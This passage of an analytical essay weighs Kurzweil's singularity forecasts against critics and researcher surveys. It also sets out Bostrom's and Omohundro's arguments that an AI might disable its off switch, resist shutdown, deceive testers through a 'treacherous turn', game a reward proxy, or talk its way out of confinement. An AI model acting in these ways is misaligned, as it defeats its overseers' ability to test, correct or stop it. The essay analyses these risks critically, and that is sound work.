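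The market is a weak safeguard too. Customers can reject a product they dislike, but they would buy a system that behaved well until it was powerful. On the website, the imaginary interviewer asks what will protect people from a pathological AI, and Kurzweil answers that it would have to be "a yet more intelligent AI". The interviewer then asks what happens if that one is also unfriendly. Kurzweil replies that the more intelligent civilisation prevails, which worries people who think the more intelligent side might not be theirs.

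His proposals for nanotechnology are much more concrete. He had already argued against Joy that broad bans would drive research underground, and in the book he adds that only a worldwide totalitarian government could enforce them. He instead wants "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up specific dangerous things. His model is a guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler helped found, under which researchers agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Kurzweil wants two exceptions, for defensive nanobots that hunt down rogue ones and for probes that explore other solar systems. He also supports a design in which a nanobot has to fetch the instructions for each copy from a secure central computer, whose operators can refuse to send them.

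Kurzweil cites as precedents the biologists who paused gene-splicing for ten months in 1975 while they agreed on safety rules, and the programmers who have mostly kept computer viruses in check without regulation. Joy was closer to this position than the headlines suggested. He told Kurzweil that he had never meant to give up whole fields, only to limit the technologies that are too dangerous. However, Kurzweil says that the safeguards for nanobots depend on the nanobots being stupid. An intelligent machine could get around them, so his case for narrow limits provides almost no guidance on AI.

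### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves disputed the 2045 date in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI, summarizes their argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would, they wrote, take a massive acceleration of neuroscience, but the work gets harder as it progresses, an effect they called the complexity brake.

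The critics' evidence, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), was that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons the more closely they look. But they also allowed that the brain is finite and obeys physical laws, so the difficulty must end somewhere. They objected to Kurzweil's date. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, a comment on the article, says the debate at the time was about when the singularity would happen, not what would follow it.

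Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book, since he cited only an essay from 2001. Kurzweil said he wrote the book to answer critics who thought software was stuck or the brain too complicated. His main answer was that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of design information once repetition is removed. He added that a whole system is often simpler to model than its parts. For example, describing how the pancreas regulates insulin is much easier than describing everything that happens in one of its cells.

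The genome argument shows that the brain's design is small enough to store, but not that anyone can work it out quickly. A short recipe can be very hard to reconstruct from the finished dish. A newborn has the complete genome but still needs years of learning before it can do anything Kurzweil would count as human-level intelligence. Allen and Greaves had the better case on the state of neuroscience.

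Yet the main route turned out to be training language models on enormous amounts of text, which engineers did in the 2020s without first finding out how the brain works. This is closest to building something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake may describe brain research correctly and still do little to slow a method that doesn't depend on that research.

### Testing "most of the experts"

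Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, criticised the exponential argument in his essay "The Singularity Is Always Near". An exponential curve never reaches infinity and rises by the same proportion each year, so the curve alone cannot single out a date. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) answered that he was comparing the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which is hard to see past from outside, and not to a point of infinite density. This answers the objection about infinity, but his date of 2045 still depends on his choice of a billionfold increase.

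In *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet denied that science is accelerating. He argued that the number of scientists has grown exponentially while progress has stayed linear, so each advance must take more effort than the last. He expected a self-improving AI to stagnate for the same reason. He also considered patent counts misleading evidence of progress because they measure how many people work in a field.

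The writer Ramez Naam put numbers on a similar idea, in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes. Naam calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. But that figure doesn't account for the team, with an intelligence of 1, having built an AI with an intelligence of 2. If the AI is as good a designer for its intelligence as the team was, it can build a successor with an intelligence of 2.8, which can build one with 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. So the improvements do fade out on Naam's assumption, but only after the machines are well ahead of the team. An exponent smaller than 2 would raise the ceiling, and if difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, there would be no ceiling.

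In a post, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) questions the benefits. The center argues that computers have improved ten-billion-fold without making anyone ten billion times happier, because people don't value computing for its own sake. Each doubling helps researchers find some new drugs or evaluate treatments better, but with sharply diminishing returns, so health improves at a rate closer to the growth of a savings account than to Moore's law. This argument concerns more computing of the familiar kind. A believer in superintelligence would reply that a machine able to do the research itself is a different input, but would still have to show that a lack of intelligence is what limits medicine.

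Kurzweil's book also mentions two sceptics. The AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter mused that human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain is. If so, the plan to copy the brain would fail, though other ways of building AI might still work. The philosopher John Searle debated Kurzweil in 1998 about whether a machine could be conscious. An unconscious machine could still discover a cure for cancer, so Searle's doubts matter mainly for uploading, because a person would not survive as an unconscious copy.

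In the table, a dash means that the critic's argument does not turn on the claim.

| Critic | The benefits are possible | Kurzweil's dates | A safe transition is the main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and Greaves | – | Dispute | Dispute (building it at all is harder) |
| Kelly | – | Disputes | – |
| Chollet | – | Disputes | – |
| Naam | – | Disputes | – |
| Hofstadter | – | Doubts | – |
| Searle | Doubtful for uploading | – | – |
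| Princeton CITP | Disputes their size | – | – |
| Davis | Disputes | Disputes | Disputes |
| Joy | Accepts much of the promise | Broadly accepts | Accepts |

Only Joy gives an answer close to the one Urban attributed to most of the experts. The critics usually object to Kurzweil's dates. They are not a random sample of experts, and someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away has little reason to discuss what it could cure. But Urban seems to have taken their silence about the benefits as agreement. Another critic, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, does not fit the table because he objects to wanting the benefits at all. He compared technology to beer, saying that one or two are good but eight are a mistake.

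### How the dates look in 2026

Kurzweil has a good record by his own count. 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012) gives his scores for 147 predictions about 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct" (they came true in 2010 or 2011), 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. An independent judge might well have been stricter, and Kurzweil made excuses even for the three he marked wrong. For example, he counted his prediction about self-driving cars as wrong but pointed out that Google's had already driven 200,000 miles.

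His medical forecasts have been much less accurate. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter about him, cites his 2009 claim that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which it could not do. The 2010s also ended without a cure for most major diseases. In 2024 he said that by 2029 diligent people would regain a full year of life expectancy for every year they lived, and that after 2029 they would regain more than a year.

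Kurzweil has not changed his forecast that AI will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and his bet with Kapor has almost the same deadline. In November 2026 he told Fortune that people had already put language and purpose inside a machine, which he described as humans expanding who they are. AI systems now match skilled professionals in many kinds of mental work, so 2029 is no longer an eccentric date for human-level AI.

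If the date proves right, it will support his prediction of cheap computing more than his account of how the software would arrive. It would also provide little support for his 2045 forecast, which requires a further billionfold increase. Kurzweil expected nanobots in the 2020s that would scan the brain and later connect it to machines, but they have not appeared. If AI arrives on his schedule and the nanobots do not, people will have to deal with machines as capable as themselves without having merged with them. That merger was his main reason for expecting the machines to share human values.

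## 2008 to 2020: The argument that the transition is the difficult part

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher David Chalmers, and Bostrom asked what a powerful machine would do if people had not merged with it first. None of them dismissed the benefits. Chalmers (2010) wrote in *The Singularity* that an intelligence explosion could cure all known diseases and end poverty, but that it could also end the human race.

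For some years it was hard to find their argument in one place. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear logical argument, so he had to construct one himself. (The Singularity Institute was MIRI's earlier name.) With the later work included, the argument goes roughly like this:

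1. Unless something stops them, people will eventually build an AI more intelligent than any human.
2. That AI or its successors will become far more intelligent still, possibly within a short time.
3. Great intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
4. Almost any final goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources, and to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal.
5. It is hard to choose a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue, and hard to make a machine pursue it.
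6. An AI with a bad goal may behave well until it is strong enough to stop pretending.
7. Once it is stronger than everyone else, nobody can correct it.

If all seven premises are true, builders who do not get the goal right beforehand will probably cause an irreversible catastrophe. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the argument in Bostrom's 2014 book, reaches the slightly weaker conclusion that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. None of the premises rules out the benefits, and several require the machine to be about as capable as Kurzweil hoped. The argument also gives no date for superintelligence. Yudkowsky (2015) wrote in *The Value Loading Problem* that his concern about superintelligence did not mean he expected it soon.

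### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers gave the most careful defence of the claim that AI will reach human level and then surpass it. He argued that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. To go beyond human level, they need a method that they can extend. Engineers can improve almost any program, and they can refine a learning process or run it for longer. Biological reproduction can't be extended this way, because doing it better wouldn't make the children more intelligent.

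To get from there to superintelligence, Chalmers relies on Good's intelligence explosion. It depends on an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain is only about 21%.

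Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing was not enormously more intelligent than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. Chalmers added that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have some of the same effects as an intelligence explosion.

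In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction could sustain itself only once each splitting atom caused, on average, at least one more to split. Similarly, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, one improvement produces about 1,700 in total before the process dies out. At 1.0006, the process can continue indefinitely. Researchers could therefore make slow, steady progress for years and then see a sudden jump.

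The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). In effect, he doubts that the number could stay above one for long. Like Chollet, he thinks that each advance takes more effort than the last, and he cites economists who found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If experiments that nobody can speed up take a fifth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking would make the whole project only five times as fast. And exponential growth in computing power has produced only roughly linear gains in tasks such as playing chess and forecasting the weather. Thorstad thinks that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't provide it.

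A believer in the explosion can reply that multiplying the number of researchers by eighteen is much easier with software than with people. *Why We Need Friendly AI* points out that if plenty of cheap computing power is available when human-level AI arrives, its owners could copy it until there were more AIs than people, each perhaps thousands of times faster than a human mind. This would help with the shortage of ideas, but much less with slow experiments. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt an explosion that takes days or weeks, but his case is weaker against AI ending up far above human level after a few decades.

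Chalmers also warned that an explosion in machines' ability to write programs might not make them much better at science, persuasion or war. That would remove much of the danger, but also the cures. Davis doubted that intelligence brings so much power, so he was consistent in rejecting both the danger and the cures.

### Intelligence does not settle the goal

A final goal is something that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could have all these skills and use them only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

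Bostrom's definition of intelligence deliberately leaves out wisdom and moral insight. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because the man could still be a brilliant planner, and a machine's power would come from planning.

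One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and therefore do it. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If he was right, and if intelligence goes with rationality, Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion should bring "a morality explosion along with it", and the machines would presumably be benign. David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Chalmers sided more with Hume but said he could not be certain. According to *The Domain of Orthogonality*, moral truths that motivate by themselves would rule out a large share of the combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom allows. Bostrom had already answered this kind of objection by saying that a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral truths fully.

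Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different problem in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). They argue that the case for danger uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. An AI could plausibly escape human control only if its intelligence were general, like a person's but greater, but it could plausibly have any goal at all only if its intelligence were merely instrumental, a skill at finding means to a given end. People can question whether their goals are worth pursuing. An AI with general intelligence could do so too, and might give up a goal such as making paperclips. An AI that could not do so would lack part of what makes human intelligence general, and it would then be unclear why it should be able to outwit everyone. The argument is invalid if its premises use different senses of the word, and if they use the same sense, Müller and Cannon think at least one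 premise is false.

The best reply is that instrumental skill may be enough for both premises, provided it covers enough subjects. A machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion could escape their control whether or not it ever questioned its goal. It could also question its goal and keep it. To judge a goal, a machine needs some standard, and one that cares only about paperclips would judge its goal by how many paperclips the goal leads to. Yudkowsky similarly says that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he doesn't want people to die. Müller and Cannon could answer that human reflection is less circular than this, since people sometimes abandon what they cared about most. Their objection leaves open whether a machine would do the same, so it makes the danger less certain but doesn't show that builders can ignore it. They also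 accept that a badly designed instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

The orthogonality thesis is easier to defend in a more limited form. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* concentrates on machines that people could actually build, and concludes that if they can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals. Caplan (2016), an economist whom Yudkowsky had challenged to name the premise he denied, readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But this doesn't establish which goals are likely. Developers don't pick goals at random, and there is no market for a machine that counts grains of sand. Bostrom's argument also needs the claim, which he makes only tentatively, that a simple goal such as calculating pi would be technically easier to build in than a concern for human welfare. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence*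 (2014) notes another assumption, that a machine could have final goals that stay stable and override everything else. People rarely have such goals, and a machine might not either.

### What almost any goal requires

In *The Basic AI Drives* (November 2007), Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have several "drives", tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted. He presented the paper at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of the presentation, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. Omohundro argues that the robot will try to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because being unable to play chess is a terrible outcome by its own standard. He says it will also copy itself to other machines, steal resources and basically behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

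Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. An agent can have a reason to stay in existence even without a survival instinct. In the Scientific American version of the argument, a robot told only to fetch coffee has an incentive to disable its off switch, because it cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off.

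Suppose the coffee robot estimates a 95% chance of success if it disables its off switch and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If its only goal is to get the coffee, it will disable the switch. To prevent this, its designers have to give it another reason to leave the switch alone, and that reason has to outweigh the gain from disabling it in every situation the robot meets.

Omohundro went further and argued that self-improving systems would come to resemble the perfectly rational agents of economic theory. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. An AI that can inspect its own design would find and remove such faults. Bostrom was less sure, because an agent who never meets anyone willing to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and removing them takes effort. He also listed cases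 in which an agent would change its final goal on purpose, such as to make a promise that others could verify.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) objects that a goal has meaning only within a search space that someone has defined. A chess program searches through legal moves, and stealing electricity isn't one of them, so a better program of the same kind would just play better chess. The objection is right about ordinary chess programs, and Omohundro's claim that his argument covers every architecture was too strong. But a program that finds cures or runs a company has to search through actions in the real world, and those include disabling its off switch.

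Bostrom also stated limits to the thesis. It applies to goals that extend into the future. An agent that can't easily gather and use resources may find that doing so isn't worth the effort, and an agent with equally powerful rivals has to consider what they will do. A powerful AI could therefore have all five incentives and act on few of them.

### A system told to cure cancer

Suppose a company builds a superintelligent system and gives it the goal of ridding the world of cancer. The system has to understand human cells better than any biologist does. It must design molecules that enter particular cells and kill them, get laboratories to make the molecules, persuade regulators and patients to accept them, and find a way around anything that goes wrong. The company wants it to have all these abilities because there may be no cure without them.

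But a system that can design a molecule to kill tumour cells can also design one to kill healthy cells, and a system that can persuade a cautious regulator can probably persuade the employee with the off switch. Killing everyone who might ever develop cancer would also eliminate the disease. To choose this plan, the system would only have to rate it as faster or more certain than a cure. It could do so without hating anyone or misunderstanding what the company meant.

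The company could add a rule that patients must survive. The system might then test thousands of drugs on people who had not agreed to take part. If the company required consent, a persuasive enough system could get it from almost anyone. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing says most of the final goals people could give an AI allow perverse interpretations like these. He proposes making the AI love humanity, which avoids a list of rules but requires someone to work out how to build love into a machine.

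The system also might not stop once it had succeeded. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using resources to check and recheck the count. A goal of eliminating cancer would give the system even more reason to continue, because healthy cells keep turning malignant. To keep the world free of cancer, it would have a reason to monitor every living body forever and to prevent anyone from interfering.

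Yudkowsky warns against concluding from this that a superintelligence will kill everyone, a mistake he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, but it would also need a motive to build them. People make the same mistake when they assume that AI will save millions of lives because it could. In both cases the result depends on the machine's motives, which its builders have to choose.

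Vinge had argued that a confined system could talk its way out, so locking it up would not solve the company's problem. Chalmers added that refusing to talk to it would not be enough, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out how to influence people who merely watched it. The builders would also have to keep information about people from reaching it. He still recommended keeping early, weaker systems inside simulated worlds with no connection to the real one.

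A better answer is to question whether a cure needs such a system. A program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, or only suggests molecules for chemists to test, doesn't need to persuade anyone or make long-term plans. Chalmers thought AI without goals of its own could be a useful first step, but he expected the arrangement to be unstable because somebody would eventually build machines that act independently. If the more limited tools can cure most diseases, there is much less reason to risk building anything more powerful.

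### Good behaviour as evidence

The company would presumably test its system before letting it treat anyone. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how such testing could fail. In his scenario, smarter AIs cause fewer accidents for years, so people reasonably come to trust that more intelligent AI is safer. Then researchers test a much more powerful system in isolation. It cooperates, they release it, and it takes over. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, and increasingly so as it gets smarter, then turns on people without warning once it is strong enough to win. Behaving well helps an AI get released, whatever its final goal is.

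On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), the philosopher John Danaher calls some of the reasoning in this chapter of Bostrom's book "interesting", with a question mark. He later compared Bostrom to theologians who say that God may allow evil for reasons people cannot understand. No amount of good behaviour counts in favour of an AI, just as no amount of evil counts against God's goodness. People who reasoned like this about everything could never trust anything.

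The strength of this argument depends on how well a treacherous system can hide. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a system is treacherous, and that each test would expose it half the time. If the system passes ten independent tests, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if a treacherous system can recognise every test and always pass, the chance stays at one in five however many tests it passes. Real systems probably fall somewhere between these cases. An AI has to be capable of some deception before it can deceive perfectly, so its early attempts might be clumsy enough for people to notice. Researchers can also look for signs of a plan in the system's internal workings, a method they have since tried on real models. The treacherous turn is therefore a good reason not to rely on behaviour alone, but it does not make all testing worthless.

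A system can also pass its tests and fail later without deceiving anyone. Yudkowsky's example is a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and to treat it as their reward. During development, a machine could get this reward only by pleasing the people around it. A superintelligence might get more of it by filling the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard answered that any recogniser good enough for a superintelligence would easily tell a picture from a person. This deals with the pictures, but a powerful machine would search for whatever scored highest, and its builders would have to be sure that no other substitute scored higher than a happy person.

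### Why there may be only one attempt

Engineers normally learn from failures. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed later designs. Yudkowsky thought this would stop working at some point in the development of AI. Programmers can rewrite the machine without its agreement while they are more capable than it is, but once it surpasses them, it may resist and would probably win. An early mistake could therefore be permanent, as Bostrom had warned in 2003.

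One error can settle the future of humanity only if the machine is also more powerful than everyone else combined, including other AIs. Yudkowsky expected a machine to become that powerful if it improved itself suddenly and then quickly gained control over the physical world. He imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person and solves protein folding, then orders custom proteins by courier and uses them to build the first molecular machines. This takes about a week, or about 19,500 years of the AI's thinking time. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. In his book, he compares humanity to gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, but he adds that people "get to make the first move".

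The economist Robin Hanson thought that a lead like this was unlikely, and argued about it with Yudkowsky at length, mostly in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson expected many projects to improve together by copying and buying one another's advances, as in most economic growth, so that no single machine could overpower the rest of the world. He was also less worried about AIs' values. Chalmers quotes his view that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers replied that a machine much more powerful than people would have little incentive to obey their laws.

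This part of the argument depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. If progress is gradual and widely shared, as Thorstad and Hanson argue, developers will probably see smaller failures first and have time to fix them. Yudkowsky accepted that in a slow scenario it might be enough for most AIs to be safe, with laws to deal with the rest. The transition could still go badly, because many small concessions to machines can add up to a loss of control. But safety would then be one serious problem among several in AI development, which is a weaker claim than that the transition is the difficult part.

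### Choosing the order

People who accept the benefits of superintelligence and worry only about the transition have little reason to want it never to exist. They ask what should be developed before it. Bostrom proposed an answer in 2002, differential technological development, and returned to it in *Superintelligence*. It means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, and it does not require anyone to give up a technology for good. If someone is going to invent both a weapon and a defence against it, people are safer if the defence comes first.

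For AI, this means methods of controlling a superintelligence should be ready before anyone can build one. Research that brings superintelligence two years closer and reliable control only one year closer makes things worse, even if the research is partly about safety. Yudkowsky considered faster computers harmful because they make it easier to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, but don't help make it friendly.

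He also explained why speeding up technologies is the more practical half of the policy. A small group with enough money can speed up a technology, but advocates have to win over a majority to slow one down, and they usually need everyone to stop it completely. Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. They agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent advanced AI, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

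Chalmers suggested ways to go slowly. He preferred that AI based on human brains come first, if possible, because its values would at least be familiar. Otherwise, developers could design early AIs to strongly oppose creating successors, and study each generation before allowing the next. This might slow an intelligence explosion, but he called it "very far from foolproof". This approach also gives the more cautious developer a slower product, the same problem Vinge saw with safety rules.

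Differential development is also difficult because safety work and capability work overlap. A method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful, which attracts money for building stronger systems. The policy is clearest for research that helps only one side, such as faster chips for capability or better ways to detect deception for safety.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, extended this concern with order to the period after the danger has passed. In *The Precipice* (2020), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within the next hundred years at about one in ten. He argued that humanity should first reach "existential security", a state in which the risk of such catastrophes is low and stays low. It could then begin what he calls the long reflection, a period of perhaps centuries in which people work out what kind of future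 would be best. During this period, people could continue work such as curing diseases, but should avoid bold, irreversible steps until they were confident about what future they wanted.

Ord's long reflection would protect against the false utopia that Bostrom warned of in 2003. It also gives some weight to Torres's objection, because a few AI developers would not get to choose the future for everyone. Hanson argued in 2021 that stopping every country, company and group of settlers from doing anything irreversible for centuries would require a very powerful government, which could itself become permanent. Ord's proposal also offers little guidance to someone who is seventy and hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing, because the long reflection begins only once humanity is secure, and most of the waiting that matters to them comes before then.

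## 2012 to 2026: What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys are an imperfect guide to how many experts share this view, but a better one than the agreement of Omohundro, Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom, who were a handful of people already worried about superintelligence. Since 2012, several groups have asked AI researchers how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity, and many researchers take both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes seriously.

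### The survey Urban quoted

Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They approached 549 people in four groups, and 170 (31%) responded. Urban took his figures from this survey.

They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being existential catastrophe. The table gives each group's average answers.

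| Group | Answered | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
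| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The people at the AGI conferences came closest to Bostrom's view. They gave extremely good outcomes and catastrophe a combined probability of 52%, more than any other group did. The most-cited authors expected milder outcomes. They thought an outcome that was good on balance was twice as likely as an extremely good one, and they gave catastrophe only an 8% chance.

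More than two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, so the bottom row mostly reflects the views of people with a special interest in the subject. Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at one of the conferences, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents to reply, but only three did, too few to show whether the others shared Dreyfus's opinion.

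The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Only 4% thought the chance would never reach 50%. The same paper reports that AI researchers had been much more sceptical at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. This partly supports Muehlhauser's guess that most AI scientists would have told Kurzweil that his vision can't happen. But simulating every aspect of human intelligence is a stricter test than doing most jobs, and a machine could cure diseases without passing it.

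### Optimists who see a real chance of disaster

AI Impacts has run larger surveys since 2016. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues contacted everyone they could find who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in the previous year, offering $50 for taking part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 people, or 15%, who responded. The survey listed the same five outcomes but defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

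Among the respondents, 68.3% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48.4% (about 33% of the whole sample) still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Of the pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Across the whole sample, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

The 33% is a rough count of people who might give the answer Urban described, but some of them surely would not. A researcher can see a 5% chance of disaster and still think building the machine will be harder than making it safe. The researcher may also have in mind a disaster that doesn't involve a loss of control. When Grace and colleagues asked about particular dangers, 73% of respondents said authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

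A deeper problem with using these answers to test the possibility claim is that a person's probability of an extremely good outcome combines how likely they think a safe transition is with how likely they think a safe transition is to lead to that outcome. Suppose one researcher gives a safe transition a 20% chance, and gives an extremely good outcome a 50% chance if the transition is safe. Another puts these chances at 95% and about 10.5%. Both will answer 10%, even though the first roughly agrees with Bostrom and the second is closer to Davis.

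To tell them apart, someone would have to ask how likely a superintelligence would be to end ageing, disease or poverty if it were already safe. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor AI Impacts asked this. They also left respondents to decide what counts as "extremely good", which could describe a world with cheap goods and better medicine where people still die at ninety. So the 64% who gave some probability to both extremes probably accept that AI could bring enormous benefits, but not necessarily the ones Kurzweil promised.

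Grace and colleagues came closer to testing the claim that a safe transition is the hard part. They summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may carry out a request literally and miss what people wanted. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. These answers support the claim that alignment is one of the hard parts, which is weaker than Urban's claim.

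Respondents also disagreed about the speed of AI progress. About 35% would have felt more optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and 38% if it progressed faster. The rest preferred the current speed. But 70% wanted society to prioritise safety research more.

### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 9%

In the 2023 survey, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. A few high answers can raise the mean above the median. For example, if five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 29%, the median (the middle answer) would be 5% and the mean (the total divided by five) would be 9%. If the highest answer were 79% instead, the mean would rise to 19% but the median would stay at 5%.

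The median therefore better describes the researcher in the middle, while the mean also reflects how worried the most worried people are. Müller and Bostrom reported means for their outcomes, so their 18% for catastrophe should be compared with the 9% mean, not the 5% median. Comparing the 9% with the 8% from their most-cited authors is fairer still, since both samples consist mainly of technical researchers. The mean in AI Impacts' 2022 survey was 14%. These figures show no clear trend over the decade.

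Medians can also be misleading when read together. In 2023, the median academic answers for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%. These add up to only 75%, although each person's answers had to total 100%, so the five medians together need not describe the views of a typical academic.

A few extreme dates can move the mean by decades. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median date for a 50% chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and one person choosing 5000 instead of 2040 would have raised the mean by about eighteen years.

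### Who answers, and what they think they are answering

In *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, Grace responded to the common suspicion that people worried about AI are more likely to fill in surveys about it. She wrote that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment.

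This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5% figure. It is less reassuring about the 85% who never replied, since nobody knows their opinions. AI Impacts did compare the backgrounds of respondents and non-respondents, and found that people working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher.

Self-selected samples can give very different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters that included many junior AI professionals. Half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% gave such outcomes a chance of 10% or more.

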